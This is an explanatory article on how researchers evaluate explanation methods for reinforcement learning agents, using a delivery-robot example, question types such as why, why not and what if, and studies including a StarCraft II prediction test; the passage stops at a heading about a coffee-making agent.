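# Judging explanations of reinforcement learning agents by the answers to standard questions

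## Agents, explanations and the questions people ask

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to choose the actions that bring it the most reward over time. RL agents have beaten professionals at poker and outplayed people at Go and chess, and engineers have tried using them to control traffic lights, heating systems and blood glucose. In much of this work, a neural network chooses the agent's actions, and nobody can tell from the network's numbers why it picked one action over another.

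Researchers in explainable RL try to make these agents understandable by building explanation methods, procedures that turn an agent's behaviour into text, images, video or graphs for a person to study. In the 1970s, the builders of expert systems such as MYCIN already wanted programs that could explain their conclusions. The name "explainable AI" caught on after the American defence research agency DARPA launched a programme for it in 2017. *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)* (Bekkemoen, 2023) reviews 189 studies of explainable RL alone, nearly all from the five years after that launch.

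Many methods can explain an agent, and researchers often judge the explanations by asking questions. They fix the questions before the evaluation and ask the same ones of every method or every participant. The field has no shared set of questions, so a set is "standard" only within the study that uses it.

### How an agent learns to choose

At each step the agent receives a description of its situation, the state. It picks an action, arrives in a new state and receives a reward, a number that may be negative. The rule by which it picks an action in each state is its policy, written π, so that π(s) = a means "in state s, take action a". The designers set the rewards. The agent adjusts its policy to raise the return, which is the sum of its rewards over a whole episode, and many agents count later rewards a little less than early ones by means of a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

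G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

For example, a robot might have to deliver a parcel along a corridor, with γ = 1 so that the return is the sum of the rewards. The reward is +10 for delivery, −1 for each step and a further −5 for entering a wet tile. The direct route takes 4 steps and crosses one wet tile, so its return is 10 − 4 − 5 = 1. A detour takes 6 steps over dry floor, so its return is 10 − 6 = 4. A robot that has learned to maximise its return takes the detour.

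How does it learn that? Q-learning, a widely used RL algorithm, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return that follows from taking action a in state s. After every try it moves the estimate part of the way towards what actually happened:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, and α is the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the estimate. For simplicity, this example treats the choice of route as a single action that earns its whole return at once and ends the episode, so the term for the next state is zero. Suppose α is 0.5 and both estimates start at 0. Over two tries of each route, the estimate for the direct route rises to 0.5 and then 0.75, while the estimate for the detour rises to 2 and then 3. With more tries the estimates settle near 1 and 4, and the robot picks the detour because its estimate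 is higher.

The robot ends up with two numbers. The parcel, the puddle and the length of the corridor all affect these numbers, but nobody can work out any of the three from a value such as 4.

### Why a sequence of choices is harder to explain than one

Much of explainable AI was developed for classifiers, simpler programs that take one input, such as a photograph, and return one label. Baier, Keane and colleagues, in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, trace this partly to the DARPA programme and the systems it favoured. Researchers have since applied the classifier methods to RL, where they work up to a point. A saliency map, for instance, highlights the parts of the input that most influence the next action. For the delivery robot, it might highlight the wet tile, so a viewer knows that the tile has something to do with the turn. But Baier and colleagues point out that such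 methods do not clarify how an action serves the agent's long-term objective, or how the agent expects to deal with what comes next.

The robot's first move illustrates the difficulty. A step towards the detour loses 1 point, and so does a step straight ahead, unless the wet tile is next. The immediate rewards therefore don't explain why the robot takes the detour. It does so to avoid a 5-point penalty further along the direct route. Because the trained robot never takes that route, someone watching it would never see the penalty.

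Bekkemoen describes the underlying difference between RL and supervised learning, the usual way to train a classifier. In supervised learning, the examples are independent and feedback is immediate. In RL, each action affects which states the agent meets next, and the reward for a good decision may arrive much later or be mixed with the rewards for other decisions. Someone trying to understand the agent therefore needs to know the short-term and long-term consequences of its actions and the rewards used to train it. They may also need to know how well it handles changes in its surroundings after training.

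There is also more to explain. Baier and colleagues distinguish the sequence of decisions, the algorithm that produced it, and the environment as the agent represents it. In the corridor, one person may want to know why the robot took six steps, and an engineer may want to know how Q-learning arrived at its estimates. A cleaner who has just dried the floor may want to know whether the robot's sensors register a shiny tile as wet. An explanation that satisfies one of them can be useless to the other two.

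Evaluation is also harder in RL. A photograph of a cat comes with the label "cat", which a researcher can use to check both the program's output and a person's understanding of the program. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, note that RL has no such labelled pairs of input and correct output. Researchers have mostly asked people to predict the agent's next action instead. Anyone can check these predictions, but training optimises the reward over an episode rather than the next action for its own sake.

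### Five questions for the delivery robot

Five types of question recur in work on RL agents. Anyone can work out the answer to each one because the robot's rewards are known.

| Type | Question about the robot | Answer that follows from the rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Why | Why did it turn off the direct route? | The detour returns 4 and the direct route 1. |
| Why not | Why did it not go straight on? | Going straight saves 2 steps but costs 5 for the wet tile, a net loss of 3. |
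| What if | What would it do if the whole floor were dry? | Go straight, since the direct route would return 6 and the detour still 4. |
| When | When does it take a detour? | Whenever the extra steps, at 1 each, cost less than the wet tiles on the direct route, at 5 each. |
| What goal | What is it working to achieve? | Delivery in few steps and with few wet tiles. |

"Why" is the least specific of the five questions. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, observe that a user who asks why an agent took an action may want to know which features of the situation led to it, or why the agent didn't take the other possible actions. "Because it has a parcel to deliver" is a true but useless answer to the question about the turn, since both routes end in delivery and earn the same +10. A contrastive question, one about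 why one thing happened rather than another, rules out that answer. Once the user names the alternative, only the differences between the routes matter, and here they are 2 steps and one puddle.

"What if" is a counterfactual question in which the person describes a change to the situation and wants to know what the agent would do. Bekkemoen also classes "how to" questions as counterfactual. In these, the person names an action and wants to know what change would lead the agent to take it. Gyevnar and Towers write this as finding an altered state s′ for which π(s′) = A, where A is the action the person has in mind. For the robot, drying the tile is such a change if A is "go straight".

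Suppose the designers of the corridor robot lower the penalty for a wet tile from 5 to 1. The direct route would then return 5 and beat the detour, but a robot that has finished learning would still take the detour. The penalty is part of the reward, which the robot uses while it learns, and its policy is then fixed until someone trains it again. Drying the floor, by contrast, changes the state. The policy responds to states, and it should respond sensibly to this one if the robot met dry floors in training. Anyone who asks a "what if" question about an agent therefore has to decide whether they mean this trained agent or an ideal one with the same aims, because an answer key that mixes the two will mark correct answers wrong.

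A person who asks "when" wants a rule that covers many situations, while an answer to "why" can cover just one. The rule in the table predicts the robot's choice even in corridors that haven't been built yet. The robot would take up to four extra steps to avoid a single wet tile, and at five the two routes tie. Because the rule is so broad, it can be neat and still fail in some part of the building where the robot behaves oddly.

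Gyevnar and Towers equate the agent's goal with the reward function it learned to maximise. The designers know that function, but an onlooker has to infer it, and one trip provides little evidence. A robot whose rewards penalised wet tiles and ignored the number of steps would also take the detour, and one rewarded for each metre it travelled might too. Towers and colleagues have tested how well people can identify agents' goals, and their results bear on how far ratings can be trusted.

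### Where the questions come from

The questions "why", "why not" and "what if" predate explainable RL. In 2009, Brian Lim and Anind Dey studied which questions people have about context-aware applications, which act on what their sensors detect about the user's surroundings. Bekkemoen lists six types of explanation for RL agents and credits them to a 2009 paper by Lim and colleagues and a 2021 survey by Mohseni and colleagues. The six are how the agent works, what it did or will do, why it did something, why it did not do something else, what it would do if something happened, and how to get it to do something from the present state. The list has no "when" question and no separate entry for goals.

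"When" is among the standard questions because of Hayes and Shah, whose 2017 method answers queries about a robot's policy in plain language. Bekkemoen recommends the method for questions of the form "when do you do _?" and "what do you do when _?". Hayes and Shah tried it on a grid world, a cart that balances a pole, and a robot that inspects parts on a conveyor belt. Bekkemoen records no user study for it.

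Researchers in automated planning, where a program computes a course of action from a model of the task, drew up their own list of questions. In a 2017 position paper on explainable planning, Fox, Long and Magazzeni included why the planner did something, why it did not do something else, and why it cannot do a given thing. They also included questions about whether it is time to make a new plan. The questions about replanning apply to any agent that acts over time, but not to a program that labels photographs. Baier and colleagues still consider explaining a change of plan an open problem.

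Liao, Gruen and Miller developed a question bank in 2020 through interviews with designers of AI products. It includes why, why not and what if questions, as well as questions about the system's data, output and performance. For example, a person might reasonably ask how often the delivery robot drops parcels, which none of the five types in the table covers.

"Why" and "why not" appear in the design list, the planning list and Bekkemoen's six questions, but the lists agree on little else. "What if" is common among people who study users and less prominent among planning researchers. The goal question is asked mainly in RL, where the reward function gives it a definite answer. Some of the divergence is to be expected, since an engineer looking for a fault and a customer waiting for a parcel need to know different things.

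None of the question lists has become the field's standard. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) reviewed more than 250 papers and a dozen earlier surveys, found that researchers also disagree on how to classify explanation methods, and proposed a new classification. Bekkemoen argues that without some standardisation of user studies, nobody can tell how a new method compares with older ones. A shared set of questions would be one way to standardise these studies, and researchers already compare methods by question coverage, the number of question types a method can answer.

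### The method's answer and the participant's answer

The word "answer" has two meanings in this literature, and they are easy to confuse. A method's answer is the output of an explanation method in response to a question about the agent. For example, when asked why the robot did not go straight, the method may output "The direct route crosses a wet tile, which carries a penalty of 5." A participant's answer is what a person says about the agent after studying an explanation. An example is the reply "go straight" from someone who has read that sentence and is asked what the robot will do once the floor has dried.

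Researchers can put the same question, such as "Why did the robot turn?", to either the explanation method or a study participant. They check the method's answer for accuracy and completeness, and use the participant's answer to judge what that person has understood.

Good answers of one kind do not guarantee good answers of the other. A method may give a correct reply in terms of action values that does not help most readers understand the agent. A participant may predict the detour correctly without help from an explanation, because people also avoid puddles. Even a false explanation ("the robot follows the wall") might lead to the right prediction if the detour happens to run along the wall.

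The distinction also determines who has to take part in a study. Bekkemoen describes three kinds of evaluation that Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed in 2017. In functionally grounded evaluation, researchers compute some property of the explanation, such as how closely it matches the agent's behaviour, and involve nobody else. In human-grounded evaluation, people do a simplified task; often they are members of the public playing a game. In application-grounded evaluation, the intended users do the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses, which is much more expensive. Researchers can test a method's answers with functionally grounded evaluation, the cheapest of the three, but they need one of the other two to test participants' answers.

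### Two uses of "qualitative"

Papers on explanation often call an evaluation qualitative, which can mean either of two things. Somebody may read an answer and judge whether its content is correct, relevant or complete, or participants may report how satisfying, clear or trustworthy they found an explanation. Gyevnar and Towers call participants' opinions subjective and contrast them with objective measures, which are based on what people can do with the explanation.

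Neither use rules out numbers. Suppose a researcher marks answers to "Why did the robot not go straight on?" out of 2, with one point for mentioning the wet tile and one for comparing it with the extra steps. "Because the detour is better" scores 0, "because the floor is wet" scores 1, and "because the wet tile has a penalty of 5 and the detour adds only 2 steps" scores 2. The researcher has to read and judge each answer, but the scores can still be averaged. Opinions are even easier to turn into numbers. Participants tick one of five boxes, and the researchers code the boxes from 1 to 5, as Towers and colleagues did, and calculate a mean.

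A table of results may then show a content score of 1.4 next to a satisfaction rating of 3.9, both to one decimal place. The content score depends on the marking scheme and the person who applied it, and a second marker can check it. The satisfaction rating depends on how the participants felt, which can't be checked against any fact about the robot. The answer "Because the detour is better" could easily earn a 4 for clarity, since it is short and easy to understand.

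### How rarely researchers ask people

Most papers on explainable RL report no user studies. Towers and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by Milani and colleagues, which found user studies in 16 of 74 papers (22%).

Bekkemoen's appendix records whether each work included a user study. Two of the 18 studies with policies simple enough to read directly, such as decision trees or short formulas, included one. The argument for such policies is that people can read them, so one might have expected more of these studies to test this with users. Of the 61 studies that build the explanation into the agent's design or training, 9 included a user study. These figures leave out the largest group, the 112 studies of methods that explain an agent after training.

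For explainable AI as a whole, *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) gives a far lower estimate, with 0.7% of papers offering evidence from a human evaluation. The estimate comes from searching titles and abstracts for terms to do with explainability, then narrowing the results with words such as "end-user", "experiment" and "interview". Of the 237 remaining papers, only 54% contained a human evaluation. The search misses user studies that the abstract does not mention, so 0.7% is probably too low. The figure is also a share of all papers that match the explainability terms, whereas the RL surveys count only papers selected as work on explanation methods. The gap between 0.7% and 22% therefore does not prove that RL researchers are thirty times as likely to test explanations with people.

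Even the 22% figure overstates how often researchers test whether people understand the agent. Gyevnar and Towers report that researchers who consult people routinely use measures such as confidence or self-reported understanding. These surveys count a study as a user study whether it asks participants to predict what the robot will do next or only asks for their opinions.

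## Comparing what different methods answer

Researchers can compare explanation methods by using each one to answer the same questions. A careful reader can then see which questions each method can address and spot obvious errors or important omissions in the answers, but can't tell from reading alone whether anyone learns from them.

### From situation to score

The researchers begin by choosing situations, preferably by a rule they write down before they see any explanation. Mishra, Soni and colleagues (2022), in *Why? Why not? When?*, rank an agent's states by criticality, which is the gap between the value of the best action and the average value of all the actions:

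C(s) = max Q(s, a) − mean Q(s, a)

In the corridor with the puddle, the delivery robot values the detour at 4 and the direct route at 1, so the criticality is 4 − 2.5 = 1.5. If the floor were dry, it would value the detour at 4 and the direct route at 6, and the criticality would be 6 − 5 = 1. Mishra and colleagues use the ranking to help people find interesting states, but researchers could also use it to choose test cases, perhaps by taking the ten most critical states and adding ten at random.

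Next the researchers decide on the questions and the facts that a good answer to each should contain. Some methods accept typed questions, while others accept only a click on an action, so the researchers may have to translate a question for each method. They should record the translations, since a method that received an easier version of the question has an advantage.

Then they generate the answers, which is simple for a method that always gives the same output. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that words its answers with a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, and warns that the answers can vary from run to run. If they run such a system five times and keep the best answer, they are comparing its best answer with another method's average answer. They can avoid this by keeping the first answer or marking all five.

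Before the judges mark the answers, somebody removes the methods' names and shuffles the answers to hide which method produced each one. This works when both methods produce text, but if one produces a chart and the other a paragraph, the judges will know which is which. The researchers could describe the chart in words, but they would then lose whatever the chart shows better than words.

Finally, the judges score each answer against written criteria. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, list twelve properties of a good explanation, several of which convert easily into criteria:

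- Relevance corresponds to what they call context, or how well the explanation fits the user's needs.
- Completeness is how much of the system's behaviour the explanation covers.
- Intelligibility combines compactness (its size), composition (how it is organised) and the use of concepts that people understand.

Making an explanation more complete tends to make it less compact, so the judges need to know in advance how much detail is enough. Nauta and colleagues also list coherence, or agreement with what people already believe. A judge who rewards coherence is rewarding plausibility, which Nauta and colleagues warn against confusing with correctness.

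*A Survey of Evaluation Methods and Metrics for Explanations in Human–Robot Interaction*, by Wachowiak, Celiktutan and colleagues, also describes a ready-made checklist by Hoffman and colleagues, in which researchers ask whether an explanation is sufficiently detailed and complete, whether it is satisfying, and whether it improves the user's understanding. A researcher can judge the level of detail by reading the explanation, but can only guess whether it improves a user's understanding unless a user is present. The survey cautions that researchers' own verdicts may be only crude approximations. It is also debatable whether explanations should be brief. One metric in the survey penalises an explanation for each rule it uses, but Zemla and colleagues found that people prefer complex explanations with several causes.

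Many published evaluations stop after generating some answers. Nauta and colleagues examined 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at twelve large computing conferences between 2014 and 2020. One in three offered only anecdotal evidence, such as examples that look reasonable. These papers have no written criteria for judging answers, do not hide which method produced each answer, and often test only one method.

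### Why not build barracks?

To grade an answer well, a judge needs to know how the method produced it. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) describes every stage of its method, the action influence model. Its example is an agent that plays a simplified version of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build bases and armies. The agent has four actions, and nine variables describe its state.

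The researchers first draw a causal graph by hand. Each arrow runs from one variable to another that it affects, and carries the name of the action that produces the effect. Two chains matter here:

- Build a supply depot: supply depots (S) → army units (Aₙ) → destroyed enemy units (Dᵤ) and destroyed enemy buildings (D_b)
- Build barracks: barracks (B) → army units (Aₙ) → destroyed enemy units (Dᵤ) and destroyed enemy buildings (D_b)

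The variables at the end of a chain represent the agent's rewards. During training, the method uses the agent's recorded experience to fit equations that estimate how much each action changes each variable. For instance, the equation for the number of supply depots depends on the number of workers (W), and the method updates it using only the moments when the agent built a depot.

To answer "Why build a supply depot?", the method starts at the variable that the action changes directly and follows the arrows to the rewards. The complete answer lists every variable on the way with its current value: S = 1, Aₙ = 22, Dᵤ = 10, D_b = 7. Because a long chain would be hard to take in, Madumal and colleagues define a "minimally complete" answer, which keeps only the first variable, the variables immediately before the rewards, and the rewards themselves. In this example, the chain is so short that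 the minimally complete answer includes every variable.

"Why not build barracks?" takes more work, because the method has to compare what the agent did with something it didn't do.

1. It records the actual state: W = 12, S = 1, B = 2, Aₙ = 22, Dᵤ = 10, D_b = 7.
2. It uses the equations to estimate a counterfactual state, in which building barracks would be the best choice: W = 12, S = 3, B = 2, Aₙ = 22, Dᵤ = 10, D_b = 7.
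3. It discards whatever is the same in both states. Only the supply depots differ, 1 against 3.
4. It adds the rewards that the actual action serves, which gives ([S = 1], [S = 3], [Dᵤ = 10, D_b = 7]).

A template then turns this result into a sentence to the effect that building a supply depot is more desirable, in order to have more supply depots, because the goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

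From the result in step 4, a player could work out that the agent has one depot and would switch to barracks at three. The sentence replaces both numbers with "more", so a player who reads it can't tell when the agent will switch. It also leaves out barracks, which the question was about, and "to have more supply depots" is barely a reason for building one. A judge using the three criteria might give the sentence full marks for intelligibility and very few for completeness, and do the reverse for the result in step 4. The researchers therefore have to decide beforehand whether they are marking the sentence or the result.

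The 3 is hard to check. By the formal definition, the method keeps the variables that precede the barracks action at their present values and simulates the ones that follow. Yet the number of barracks stays at 2, and the only value that changes is the number of supply depots, which is not in the chain that Madumal and colleagues give for barracks. They call the 3 an optimal value but do not show the calculation. They acknowledge that needing a hand-drawn graph is a weakness. If the researchers forget an arrow, no answer will mention the effect it represents. They tested their explanations on people, who saw the sentence next to a picture of the relevant part of the graph.

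### Answers made of conditions

Mishra and colleagues' PolicyExplainer answers "why", "why not" and "when" questions with a chart that contains no causal chain. The system records which action the agent prefers in each state and fits a decision tree to those choices. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the robot is already carrying a box, that ends in an action.

For a "why" question, PolicyExplainer finds the state's path through the tree and displays the conditions along it. For "why not", it looks for the most similar state in which the agent would take the other action, and shows the conditions for both states together. It measures similarity as the straight-line distance between the states' features, so each feature's scale affects which state counts as most similar. For "when", it finds every branch that ends in the action and shows the three that cover the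 most states. The chart has a horizontal line for each feature, with a coloured band marking the values that lead to the action.

Mishra and colleagues demonstrate the system on a robot that can hold two boxes but has learned to carry only one at a time. A user asks why it moved east instead of picking up a second box. The chart shows that the robot moves on when it is holding a box and picks one up when its hands are empty. The answer to a "when" question confirms that it picks up a box only if it isn't already holding one.

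These answers give the exact condition under which the agent would act differently, whereas the StarCraft sentence names a goal instead. The box robot's user can now predict what the robot will do but still doesn't know what it gains by making two trips. Judges will prefer the causal method if they want reasons and PolicyExplainer if they want usable predictions.

Mishra and colleagues also compared their system, PolicyExplainer, with the text method of Hayes and Shah. Ten computer science students who weren't RL experts studied both systems' answers to the same three types of question. The researchers chose the states in advance and varied the order of the two systems, which made the comparison more careful than the evaluations in most papers. But the students knew which system they were using. The text method also listed every condition under which an action occurs, while PolicyExplainer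 showed at most three for a "when" question and let users consult its other charts. The students found the charts much easier to understand. The pictures and the shorter answers may both have contributed, and the comparison can't separate their effects.

### A language model that picks the tool

TalkToAgent (Kim et al., September 2025) uses a language model to choose an explanation tool for each typed question. One tool estimates how much each input pushed the agent's action up or down. Another breaks the expected reward into parts, and others simulate what would have happened under a different action or a different policy. A second language model then writes a short answer from the tool's output. In the tests, the agent controls two pumps to keep the water in two tanks at set levels.

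In the paper's most precise result, the best of four language models picked the right kind of tool for 97.5% of the 90 questions that Kim and colleagues wrote. A question that goes to the wrong tool will get an irrelevant answer, but a system can pick the right tool every time and still write poor answers.

Kim and colleagues judged the answers by reading the output for three kinds of question, and concluded that the explanations were accurate and intuitive. They used no written criteria or outside judge, and they did not test a rival method on the same questions.

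The TalkToAgent paper compares its method with three earlier ones in a table of the types of explanation each supports. TalkToAgent has a tick in all six columns, and none of the others has more than three. Two columns are for kinds of counterfactual that the paper introduces: changing the agent's style of behaviour ("more conservative") and replacing its whole policy. A third is for answers in natural language. Without those three columns, a 2024 method by Towers, Du, Freeman and Norman has as many ticks as TalkToAgent. If the table had a column for "when" questions, PolicyExplainer would have a tick there and TalkToAgent would not, because Kim and colleagues leave explaining the policy as a whole to future work.

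### Two methods for the delivery robot

Suppose researchers want to compare two methods for explaining the delivery robot's choices. The reward method adds up the rewards on the routes open to the robot at that moment. The rule method fits if-then rules to the robot's choices in many corridors, without access to the rewards. The judges give each answer one point each for relevance, completeness and intelligibility. An answer is complete if it includes the facts needed to answer the question, and a missing answer scores 0.

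| Question | Reward method | Score | Rule method | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why did it turn off the direct route? | The wet tile costs 5 and the detour costs only 2 more in steps. | 3 | One tile is wet and the detour adds only 2 steps. | 2 |
| Why did it not go straight on? | Going straight saves 2 but loses 5 on the wet tile. | 3 | It goes straight on when the direct route is dry, and here one tile is wet. | 2 |
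| What if the whole floor were dry? | No answer | 0 | It would go straight on, because there would be no wet tile to avoid. | 3 |
| When does it take a detour? | No answer | 0 | When the detour adds fewer than 5 steps for each wet tile it avoids. | 3 |
| What is it working to achieve? | Delivery in few steps and with few wet tiles. | 3 | No answer | 0 |
| Total | | 9 | | 10 |

The rule method loses a point on each of the first two questions because it doesn't explain why a wet tile matters more than two extra steps. It still scores higher, 10 to 9, because the reward method can't answer two of the questions.

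The result depends on which questions the researchers included and how much each one counts:

| How the researchers count | Reward method | Rule method |
|---|---|---|
| All five questions equally | 9 | 10 |
| Without the "when" question | 9 | 7 |
| Without the goal question | 6 | 10 |
| "What if" counts double | 9 | 13 |
| Average over answered questions only | 3.0 | 2.5 |

The answers and the judges' marks are the same in all these rows. Researchers who built the reward method could drop "when", saying they are interested in single decisions, and their method would win. A method can also get a perfect average by answering only easy questions, so coverage and quality need separate figures. In the last row, the reward method answers three of the five questions and averages 3.0, while the rule method answers four and averages 2.5.

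### Which questions deserve the most weight

Researchers could base the weights on what people want to know. Madumal and colleagues and Mishra and colleagues both cite the same 2009 study of context-aware software to justify choosing "why" and "why not", which the study found were the questions most in demand. More recent data on robots suggest different priorities. For *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) showed 100 people videos and written reports of robots doing housework, and asked what questions about its behaviour they would want the robot to be able to answer. The researchers collected 1,893 questions and sorted them into 12 categories.

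Why-questions, including contrastive ones, made up 9.8% of the questions. The largest category, at 21.4%, was about details of what the robot had done, such as which ingredients it put in a salad. Participants also rated how important it was that a robot could answer each question. Why-questions had the second-lowest average rating of the 12 categories. Questions about potential problems, such as what happens if the robot drops something, had the highest, although they made up only 6.1% of the total.

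The number of questions in each of the dataset's subcategories can serve as a weight for the delivery robot comparison. Roughly matched, the subcategories contain 136 "why" questions, 54 "why not", 77 "what if" and 16 about goals. No named subcategory corresponds to "when" in the sense of a general rule, so that question gets a weight of 0. Multiplying each score by its weight gives the reward method 618 points and the rule method 611, practically a tie. One more point for the rule method's first answer would put it well ahead. Weighting by importance instead would count "what if" more and "why" less, which would help the rule method.

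These weights come from people thinking about housework. Among them, novices asked more about simple facts, while people with more experience of robots asked more about difficult situations and how the robot makes decisions. The five standard types account for only about 15% of the questions, so a method could score full marks on all five and still leave most of the questions unanswered.

No set of weights suits everybody, so researchers should publish the score for each question and let readers apply their own weights. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) similarly gives separate results for participants' answers to "when", "why not" and "what" queries about a team of search-and-rescue agents.

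### Hand-picked cases and authors as judges

All five full answers that Kim and colleagues print for TalkToAgent concern the same 200 seconds of an 8,000-second run. Around that time, the water level in one tank moved away from its target before moving towards it, and they say they selected such moments to build example questions. Mishra and colleagues went further with the box robot. They trained it to be overcautious, then described an imaginary user, Gary, who notices the odd behaviour and asks exactly the question that reveals it.

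Picking examples like this has some justification, because people tend to want an explanation when something surprises them, and a random sample of the tank run would mostly show water staying at the right level. But an author who picks the moment after seeing the answers can pick one where the method does well. A rule such as "every moment when a level moves away from its target" would still find the puzzling cases, including those the method handles badly.

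Another disadvantage of authors judging their own method is that they know too much. Someone who has just calculated that the agent needs three depots will read "to have more supply depots" and mentally fill in the number, while an outsider will notice that it is missing. Two outsiders marking separately would be even better, since their disagreements show where the criteria are vague.

Still, close reading can uncover faults that a total doesn't show. Kim and colleagues asked TalkToAgent why the agent didn't do the opposite with its pumps, to stop the first tank's level from moving the wrong way. In the main text, they report that the opposite action immediately relieved the problem in the first tank, but made it worse in the second and harmed control overall. The full answer in their supplement describes how badly both tanks went wrong but doesn't mention the relief, so the user wouldn't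 learn that the idea had partly worked. A judge who checked only whether the answer reached the right verdict on the idea would have given it full marks.

Even a careful outsider can't detect some errors by reading an answer. In the same supplement, Kim and colleagues report correcting an error in the tool that estimates how much each input influences the agent. The correction changed the numbers slightly and left their main conclusions intact. But the answer in the main text, which they had judged accurate, came from the uncorrected tool, and a reader could not have known this from its wording.

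## Test questions with a known correct answer

To test whether people learn from an explanation, researchers show it to them and then ask them questions about the agent. They choose questions whose correct answers they already know, usually because they have run the agent and recorded what it did. Answer accuracy is the share of participants' answers that match the correct ones, so nobody has to judge how well an answer is worded.

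For the delivery robot, the researchers might choose twenty corridors, put the trained robot in each one and note whether it takes the detour. One group of participants studies the robot's explanations for a few other corridors, while a second group only watches videos of the robot in those other corridors. Both groups then predict whether the robot will take the detour in each of the twenty test corridors. If the first group gets 16 right on average and the second gets 13, the explanations raised the average score by three.

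The answer key records how the trained agent behaves, including its mistakes, rather than how an ideal agent with the same aims would behave. Some agents choose partly at random, so researchers have to run them many times in each situation and drop the situations where the agent is almost evenly split between choices.

### What researchers can ask

Gyevnar and Towers catalogued the questions that researchers can mark against a known correct answer. They illustrated these questions with a small invented game in which soldiers protect farmers from skeletons and an RL agent controls one of the soldiers.

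The simplest question is what the soldier will do next. Participants choose from north, south, east, west and attack, and the researchers get the correct answer by running the policy on that state. They can also ask for the next several actions, or for the action the agent considers worst. The question works badly for agents with a continuous range of movements, such as a robot arm, because the researchers have to pick a few movements to offer and their choice affects how hard the question is. Participants may also guess. An agent often takes hundreds or thousands of actions to reach its goal, so a participant could predict every step north without realising that the soldier is going to defend a farmer.

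Researchers can also ask what the agent is trying to achieve overall. They write several reward functions that don't overlap, train a separate agent on each, and ask participants to pick one agent's goal from a list written in plain language. For the soldier, the list might include protecting the villager, only killing skeletons, and dying as soon as possible. Strange goals are useful because participants won't arrive at them by common sense. The test takes considerable work, since every goal on the list needs its own trained agent. Towers and colleagues have built a test of this kind around the arcade game Ms. Pacman. The answer key records what the researchers trained the agent to do, so it is accurate only to the extent that the training worked.

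A sub-goal lies between the next step and the final aim, for example "go over the nearest bridge". In long episodes, developers often want to know the agent's sub-goal. But Gyevnar and Towers know of no objective way to determine an agent's true sub-goal, and they expect that researchers will have to label the states by hand. Two researchers might label the same walk "cross the bridge" and "get closer to the farmer", so the correct answer would be partly a matter of opinion.

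Finally, researchers can ask participants what would have to change for the agent to act differently. Participants choose from a list of changes, such as removing the nearest skeleton or moving the villager three tiles, or they edit the scene themselves. The researchers check an answer by running the policy on the altered scene, which is quick. If they ask for the smallest change that would work, they also have to show that no smaller change would, which can take a lot of computation.

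Gyevnar and Towers also suggest timing the answers. An explanation that people can use in ten seconds is better than an equally accurate one that takes them a minute, though response times are very noisy.

### Eight predictions in StarCraft II

In an early model of this design, Madumal and colleagues used next-action questions in 2020 to test their causal explanations, which trace an action along a chain of effects to the agent's rewards. They recruited 120 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and split them evenly into four groups. The first group saw the causal explanations. The second saw a detailed version, with a graph that also included the game's smallest individual actions. The third saw explanations from an older method, which only identify a variable that the action is likely to increase. The fourth watched the game with no explanation.

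Participants first learned to recognise the agent's actions from five clips, and anyone who then failed to identify them could not continue. In the main part, participants watched five 15-second clips. Those with explanations could ask several questions about each clip, about why the agent did or did not take an action. For the test, participants watched eight more 10-second clips and chose what they thought the agent would do next.

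On each of the eight questions, participants earned 2 points for a correct prediction, 1 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong prediction, for a maximum of 16. Answering "I don't know" every time would score 8. The group without explanations averaged 8.53, which could mean that they made many predictions and got about half of them right, or that they made hardly any.

Madumal and colleagues dealt with this by rescoring the test with 0 points for "I don't know":

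| Condition | Mean score out of 16 | Mean with 0 for "I don't know" | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal explanation | 10.90 | 10.90 | 68% |
| Detailed causal explanation | 10.20 | 10.10 | 63% |
| Older method | 8.97 | 8.93 | 56% |
| No explanation | 8.53 | 8.47 | 53% |

The means barely changed, which implies that participants chose "I don't know" only a few times in 960 answers. Those without explanations therefore did make predictions, and got 53% of them right. How good that is depends on the number of options. Madumal and colleagues do not make clear whether participants chose between two actions or three, besides "I don't know". Blind guessing would get half right with two actions and a third right with three.

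In the original scoring, the causal group beat the group without explanations by 2.40 points (p = 0.006) and the older method by 1.97 points (p = 0.034). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the explanations had no effect. The paper's running text swaps the two values, but its table and the rescored results support the order given here. The confidence interval for the 2.40-point difference runs from 0.5 to 4.3 points, so the benefit could be as small as a quarter of one of the eight predictions or as large as two predictions.

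The detailed causal explanations did not differ significantly from any other condition, so the extra detail brought no visible benefit. People who read the older method's explanations, which look sensible, predicted the agent's behavior about as well as people who read no explanation. They scored 0.43 points higher, with a p-value of 0.93.

Participants also rated the explanations on a five-point scale after each of the five clips. The causal explanations scored higher than the older method's for completeness (by 0.87 points), sufficient detail (by 1.01) and satisfaction (by 0.74), and all three differences were statistically significant. Compared with no explanation, only the rating for detail was significantly higher. The causal group predicted the agent best, but its ratings of its own understanding were not significantly higher, averaging 0.33 points above the group without explanations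 and 0.40 above the older method's group. With 30 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

Trust didn't change significantly either, on any of four measures: how confident people were in the agent and whether they found it predictable, reliable and safe. Madumal and colleagues suggest that people may need more time with an agent before they trust it, or that their agent may not be a trustworthy player. If the second suggestion is right, the null result counts in the explanations' favor, since understanding a poor player better shouldn't make anyone trust it more.

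### Working out why a coffee-making agent failed

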